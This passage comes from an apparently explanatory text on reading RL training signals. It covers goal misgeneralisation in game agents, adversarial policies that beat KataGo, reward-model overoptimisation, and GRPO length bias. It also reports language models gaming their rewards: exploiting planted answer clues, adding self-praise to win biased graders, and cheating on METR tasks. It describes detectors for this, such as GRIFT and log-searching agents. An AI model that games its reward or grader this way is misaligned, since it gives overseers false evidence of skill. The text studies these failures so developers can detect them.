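In Freeway, probably the clearest case, the player guides a chicken across a road. When all the cars were stopped, which should make crossing trivial, people doubled their score, but the PPO agent's score fell by three-quarters.

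Ms. Pac-Man is a counterexample, because people also did worse in the new maze, by 37% on the formula above, so the new maze may not be a simplification. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned safe routes that no longer worked. The second explanation would mean that people overfit too. The agents' performance still fell far more, by 98% for PPO and 87% for IMPALA. People's scores also fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but raises the reward for a successful robbery.

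The human comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, after nearly half an hour with the original, so practice may account for part of the improvement. A control group that played the original game twice would have measured this. The people were also beginners with much room to improve, while several of the agents started near the maximum score and could hardly improve. But neither weakness explains why an agent that beats its Pong opponent by 18 points loses by 15 when the opponent moves less.

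### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent's score can fall even if it still pursues the right goal, because it may no longer be able to recognise the objects or control its movements. In Boxing, changing only a colour lowers the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, most likely because the agent can no longer find its own boxer. Two other agents, trained with the same algorithm on simplified images of the game's objects, still scored 80 and 96. These results give no evidence that the first agent was pursuing a different goal.

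Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the agent that follows a bot around the spheres. When the agent followed a misleading bot, it moved skilfully past obstacles to the wrong spheres. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Pursuing the wrong goal was the worse failure because it led to large penalties, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually gets a return of 0 or 1.

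Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing two probabilities of the observed path. The first is its probability if it came from an agent heading for some goal, averaged over all the goals the agent might have. The second is its probability if it came from a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule, averaged over all such rules. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher, they count the agent as having a wrong goal.

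They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position were about eight million times more probable under the first explanation, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route were more probable under the second. The method classified both kinds of path correctly, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. The calculation also averages over a list of possible goals that somebody has to write down.

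Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They propose checking whether the agent can learn to do the task well there with only a little extra training, compared with training from scratch. An agent that needs as much training as an untrained one has probably lost the skill or never had it.

An engineer can apply the same ideas without the formula. She should write down the most likely substitute goal before the test and work out what each explanation predicts. For CoinRun with the coin moved, the predictions are:

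| What the agent does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Collects the coin far more often than an agent that ignores it | It learned to reach the coin |
| Passes the coin and gets to the end safely | It learned to move right |
| Dies or gets stuck, even when the coin is at the end | It has lost a skill |
| Heads for the coin but fails to reach it | It has the right goal but not enough skill |

She also needs a control test that is just as unfamiliar but where both goals still lead to the same place. For example, she could change the scenery and keep the coin at the end. If the agent fails there too, its failures with the moved coin are weak evidence about its goal. If it succeeds in the new scenery but runs past a moved coin within easy reach, a loss of skill is unlikely to explain why it missed the coin.

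By this standard, the Pong scores alone don't prove that the agents had the wrong goal. They do show that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, which is a flaw. To find out whether the goal was also wrong, somebody would have to record where the agent's own paddle goes. If it lines up with the motionless opponent while the ball passes elsewhere, the agent is skilfully matching the wrong object, but if it moves aimlessly, the agent has lost the information it needs to play.

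A wrong goal better explains some of the other results. The Kangaroo agents, which had learned to fight monkeys, scored close to zero once the monkeys were gone and the way to the joey was safe. The Seaquest agents may have a similar problem, since people scored over 12,000 without any enemies while most agents scored almost nothing. But an unfamiliar screen may also have confused the agents, and the test did not control for this.

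The two kinds of failure need different fixes. An agent that fails because the colours changed needs more visual variety in training. That would not help an agent that has learned to move right, because the coin would still be at the end of every level. It needs levels in which moving right does not lead to the coin. But if the engineer only has to decide whether to use the agent in the new conditions, either kind of failure is enough reason not to use it.

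### Looking inside the policy

Instead of running these experiments, an engineer might examine the policy directly. One popular method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the agent's decision. In 2017, Sam Greydanus and colleagues made such maps for Atari agents by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's preferences between actions changed. A large change meant the patch was important.

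In Pong, maps of this kind can be misleading because they show which parts of the screen affect the agent's decision but not how the agent uses them. Blüml and colleagues note that maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is what most people would expect from a good player. The maps cannot reveal that the agent is using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, so a viewer would naturally conclude that it follows the ball and watches its opponent. The variation with the motionless opponent revealed the agent's reliance on the paddle because the paddle no longer moved with the ball.

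Saliency maps are more useful when the shortcut is somewhere the intended task gives the agent no reason to look. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that hinted at the best move, and the maps showed these agents concentrating on the hints. Their Pong maps also led them to revise their explanation of a winning shot. They had thought the agent was luring its opponent out of position, but during the shot it paid attention to little besides its own paddle. They concluded it was repeating a sequence of moves that always worked against this predictable opponent.

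Algorithms such as PPO also train a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. Its estimates don't always reflect the goal the policy has learned. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the wall was permeable, the policy ran straight through it and away from those positions. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so an engineer who used the critic's values to predict the agent's behaviour in this test would have been wrong.

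A more direct approach is to train a policy that people can read. SYMPOL, which Sascha Marton and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They tried it on DistShift, a small gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. The layout stays the same throughout training. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned to follow the open path rather than look for the goal. They didn't need to test it on a changed level to see this, and they then retrained it on random layouts.

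Readable policies work best when the inputs mean something, such as the distance to an object. A tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels would be hard to interpret even if it were short. Reading a tree also doesn't show what a neural network trained on the same task has learned, since the network may have learned a different shortcut. Readable policies can also be fragile. In HackAtari, agents based on decision trees and lists of objects lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games, which was better than the standard PPO agents, but their scores still dropped sharply on other games.

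Inspection therefore mainly helps the engineer form hypotheses. If a map highlights the opponent's paddle or a tree does not include the goal, the engineer knows what to change in the next test.

### Training an opponent to find failures

In all these tests, a person had to guess which change would matter. When the agent has an opponent, the engineer can automate the search by training a second agent, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of the first. The adversary earns reward only when the first agent loses, so training steers it towards the first agent's weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of.

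In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human players learned the strategy and beat KataGo with it.

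Ordinary games would not have revealed this. The agent could win 300 games in a row against typical opponents and still lose 97% of its games against the adversary, because typical opponents almost never play the way the adversary does.

Later work suggests that such weaknesses are hard to remove. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. When an agent has learned to survive one adversary, researchers therefore need to test it against a newly trained one before concluding that the weakness is gone.

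The Go results also show that after an adversary makes an agent fail, the engineer still has to work out why. There is no sign that KataGo was pursuing anything other than a win. It misjudged an unusual position, so the failure reflects a gap in skill, not a wrong goal. If a strong adversary finds no weakness, that is some reassurance, though a better-trained adversary might still find one. How much a weakness matters depends on whether anyone in the agent's future environment would have a reason to look for it.

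## Reading reward and response length when training language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and each action is choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An episode is one answer, or a whole session if the model uses tools such as a search engine. The episode terminates when the model produces an end marker, unless a limit on tokens or turns truncates it first. Episode length is the number of tokens or turns.

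The reward usually comes from one of three sources:

| Source | How it scores an answer | What the average reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on code | Share of answers that pass |
| Rubric | Another language model grades the answer against written criteria | The grader's average mark |
| Learned reward model | A network trained on people's choices between answers predicts what they would prefer | Average predicted preference |

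### Over-optimising a learned reward model

With a learned reward model, the average reward can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model to provide the "true" score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked both that model's score and the "true" score.

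They measured how far the language model π had moved from its starting point π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and used its square root as the distance d:

KL = E[ ln( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) ], averaged over answers from π

d = √KL

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With the true score set to 0 at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

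Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model. The true score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

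The table uses invented constants for reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and assumes that the small reward model's score rises in proportion to d, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at large distances.

| Distance d | Score from the reward model | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

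The middle column shows the average episode reward that a developer sees. Its trend doesn't change when the true score peaks.

Normally distributed random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high scores then partly selects for noise, so each extra point from the reward model brings only half a point of true score on average, but the true score still rises. A fall suggests that the reward model systematically overrates some answers, although noise with a different distribution could also cause one.

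Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the true score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, only the larger networks learned to park cars.

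Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the true score at any given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers how far a developer should let the model move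 from its starting point, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis of selection methods like best-of-n in which the true score can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. For instance, a reward model that adds five points to every answer's true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

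### The gap between proxy score and task score

Wahi defines the gap for a policy π as

g(π) = J₁(π) − J₂(π)

where J₁ is the expected score on the proxy and J₂ the expected score on the intended task. The definition requires both scores to be on a common scale, because changing the units or zero point of the proxy changes the gap. Subtracting the gap of the starting model, g(π₀), separates an error that was there from the beginning from one that grew during optimisation.

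Even on a common scale, the gap does not show whether the model improved:

| Case | Proxy score | Task score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at the task | 60 → 80 | 50 → 60 | 10 → 20 |
| No better at the task | 60 → 80 | 50 → 50 | 10 → 30 |
| Worse on both | 60 → 50 | 50 → 45 | 10 → 5 |

The gap doubles in the first case, where training helped, and halves in the last, where training did harm. Wahi therefore recommends reporting the two scores separately as well.

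The paper offers definitions and worked illustrations rather than new experiments on language models, but it describes a case from a working system. Revising the prompt raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects. Nobody had retrained the model, so a proxy can improve without better performance on the task even when no reinforcement learning is involved.

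### Correct answers for the wrong reason

A program that checks final answers will pass a correct answer even if the model reached it without solving the problem, though such a program seems harder to fool than a reward model. Wang, Pham and colleagues studied this in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (April 2026) by planting clues to the answers in maths and programming problems and training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on them. To measure the model's true accuracy, they counted an answer as correct only if the model still got it right when the clue was misleading.

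| Model, maths problems | True accuracy | Accuracy with the clue present |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on problems without clues | 48.4% | – |
| Trained with clues, stopped at step 10 | 30.5% | 42.0% |
| Trained with clues, no intervention | 5.7% | 67.9% |

The right-hand column is close to what the training reward measures. It rose by about 26 points after step 10, while true accuracy fell by about 25. In programming, accuracy with the clue rose from 49.5% to 81.9%, while true accuracy fell from 19.6% to 16.2%. In both cases, someone who trained until the reward plateaued would have kept the worse model.

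The paper's detector, GRIFT, looks for signs of this in the model's internal calculations. For each answer, it computes the gradient, here the change to the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely, and compresses it into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads 16 answers from each group and labels one group as reward hacking. GRIFT scores every other answer by its distance from the centres of the two groups.

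The researchers measured detection by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. GRIFT scored about 80% on both programming and logic questions, compared with about 60% for the best existing method. A language model that only read the written reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. The comparison slightly favoured GRIFT because it was the only one of the three with a labelled sample to learn from.

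GRIFT works less well once more than 90% of the answers are hacked, because its clustering algorithm tends to make groups of similar size. A developer would therefore have to run it early and often, before the reward curve looks concerning.

The detector can also help repair a model. Starting from the checkpoint at step 10, the researchers generated new answers, kept correct ones that GRIFT classified as honest, and trained the model to imitate them. True accuracy in maths rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose among the correct answers at random. Both are far below the 48.4% from training on data without the clues, so removing the clues works better when they are known.

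The logic questions had no planted clues, but they were multiple-choice, so the model could earn reward by guessing. GRIFT's filter raised test accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for a random choice of correct answers and 50.4% for the best rival filter. On the 230 test questions, GRIFT's lead over that rival is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.

### When the grader has a bias

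For tasks without a single right answer, such as giving health advice, developers often have a language model grade answers against a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues gave such a grader a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. An answer that scored 0.4 on the rubric could therefore receive 0.9 in total and beat an answer that scored 0.6 but lacked the feature.

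They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with eight combinations of task and bias. In six of them, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The other two showed no reward hacking, perhaps because the rewarded feature was rare in those tasks and the model needed longer to find it.

Models trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower on two tests than they had before training. On an instruction-following test, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On a health test, it fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the instruction-following model with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, slightly above the original 10.3. The researchers suspect that the judge model in that test favors some of the same habits.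 If so, keeping a judge model out of training is not enough to make it an independent measure of outcomes.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two smoothed signals had both passed a threshold. The signals were the difference between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Hacking started between steps 68 and 478. It started early when good answers initially had the feature about as often as bad ones, or slightly more often. In the two self-praise runs, where good answers had the feature less often, hacking started at steps 460 and 478.

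Developers outside the laboratory can see only the total reward, so the study also tested detectors that could not see the bonus. The best detector was a language-model agent that searched the training logs, compared early answers with late ones, and narrowed down when a suspicious behavior began.

| Run | Start of hacking | Range of plausible starts | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
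| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

Its errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where the start was hardest to define. Monitors that judged answers one at a time missed three of the six runs, and showing them the reward did not help. This makes sense because a single flattering answer may look harmless, and the problem appears only when such answers become much more common.

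The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, each with one planted bias. It therefore shows how well the agent identifies when a known kind of problem began, but not how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none.

### When longer answers are longer wrong answers

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. The new model's answers grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at greater length and check its own work.

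Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of the growth may come from the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in the answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's weight is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ, divided by the answer's length.

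Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so the advantage is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table compares the weight per token in a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer.

| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.0025 |

GRPO discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one, so over many updates the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, it encourages tokens in short answers more strongly than tokens in long ones, which pushes correct answers to be shorter.

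Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 if only one is, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much in the second case. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in a variant called Dr. GRPO. This stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, and the model reasoned as well as before. They also found the division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, so training without GRPO may still have the same bias.

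Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when designers add a small side reward, such as a bonus for brevity. Suppose two answers are both wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.02 for being short. The mean reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards alone determine the advantages whenever all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, so it uses pass-or-fail rewards where possible.

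It is less clear how much the length bias matters in practice. *R²PO* (2026) compared a base model with the same model after 100 steps of GRPO, on 100 school maths problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The increase is in the predicted direction, but it is only 5%, and training had only just begun. Wrong answers were also longer before training, so a long answer may simply mean that the question was hard.

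*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. It reports a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, where correct answers dominate the updates and the model's answers become shorter. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that hard training questions, where most answers are wrong, push the model towards longer answers until it can solve most of them. Whether answers get longer or shorter during training may therefore depend on the algorithm and the difficulty of the questions as well as on how the model reasons.

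The bias may also affect length more than ability. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, then repeated the experiment with the variant that removes the bias and found the same pattern of performance.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that people mistake disproportionately long wrong answers for a sign that a model is learning to reason. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because of useful reasoning, and Liu and colleagues say only that the bias may have contributed. They also found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. These phrases became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

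As with other agents, a developer should plot length separately for each outcome, here correct and wrong answers to a fixed set of questions, because a rise in accuracy can change the overall average by itself. If correct answers average 200 tokens and wrong ones 600, the overall average falls from 400 to 280 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The developer should also record how many answers reach the token limit, since a checker will usually mark an unfinished answer as wrong.

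### Higher test scores from meaningless rewards

A separate test score is better evidence than the training reward, but it doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The table shows how much the model's score rose on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

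| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |

The reward curve cannot show an improvement like the last one, because the average of random rewards depends only on the rate set in the random generator, not on what the model writes. The curve stays flat while the outcome measure rises by 21 points, which is the opposite of what happens in reward hacking.

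The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. Shao and colleagues attribute this to habits Qwen already had. Qwen often solved problems by writing code, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote code. Training raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative. Random rewards should not favour any behaviour on average, but GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours what the model already does often, and the gains from random rewards disappeared when they removed the limit.

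Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's score can easily change without the model gaining any new ability. They varied the template, which is the standard text that developers put around a question. One Qwen model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its own template, 69.0% with no template and 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template. If a developer started training with that last template, the reward could climb steeply from zero while the model only recovered an ability it already had.

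Two replies question the tests themselves. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly in more than half the cases, so it had probably seen the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that several papers understated models' scores before training, which made the gains look larger.

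These replies weaken the idea that random rewards teach mathematics, but they also give developers more reason to do a control run. A developer can train the same model once with the intended reward and once with random rewards, then compare the gains on problems written after the model's training data ended. If the random run achieves most of the improvement, the intended reward function explains little of it.

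### A final reward that hides a wrong choice

In a session with tools, the model may take many turns, and the logged reward may be the sum over all turns or only the final score. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) shows how different the two can be. In a simulated field survey, the model first chooses its equipment. The simulator then draws the terrain, and the model uses the same equipment on every later turn. A choice counts as correct if it suits most of the terrain.

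The researchers ran 29,982 complete sessions with a model that they had not yet trained on the task.

| | Correct equipment | Wrong equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final reward | 0.930 | 0.951 |
| Mean reward summed over the session | 3.26 | 1.90 |

The final reward includes no direct penalty for unsuitable equipment, so it is close to 1 for both choices and slightly higher for the wrong one. In sessions with seven or more turns in the field, both averages were about 0.999. More sessions would only give a more precise estimate of this misleading difference. The summed reward clearly separates the two choices because it includes what the model earned on each survey turn.

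This experiment tests the reward rather than the model's judgement, because the model had to choose before the terrain was known. It also suggests a variant of ranking trajectories before training, in which researchers sort some real sessions by whether an important decision was right and check whether the logged reward differs in the expected direction.

A reward can also vary for reasons unrelated to the decision a developer wants to improve. In another of the study's tasks, the model should decline a request when the tool it needs is missing. In one group of sessions, the model declined correctly every time, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. Chen and colleagues therefore rerun the rest of a session several times after the same decision. If the average outcome differs between decisions by more than chance would explain, training on that decision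 is likely to help.

Their results also include a near-perfect practice score that brought little improvement elsewhere. In tasks where the user leaves out a necessary detail, training on whole sessions reached a score of 0.997 in the practice environment. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 45%, or three more correct items out of 200. Training on the single decision that their method selected reached a practice score of only 0.77 but 47.3% on the public test, averaged over four seeds. The whole-session run had only one seed, so the difference between the methods is uncertain, but the practice score was a poor guide to which model would do better on the public test.

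### One model, three scores

The choice of what counts as success can matter even more when a model cheats during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those attempts gave about 71 hours.

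These scores come from evaluating a finished model, so they do not show how its reward changed during training. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the 11.3-hour horizon, of the three, is within the range it can measure well.
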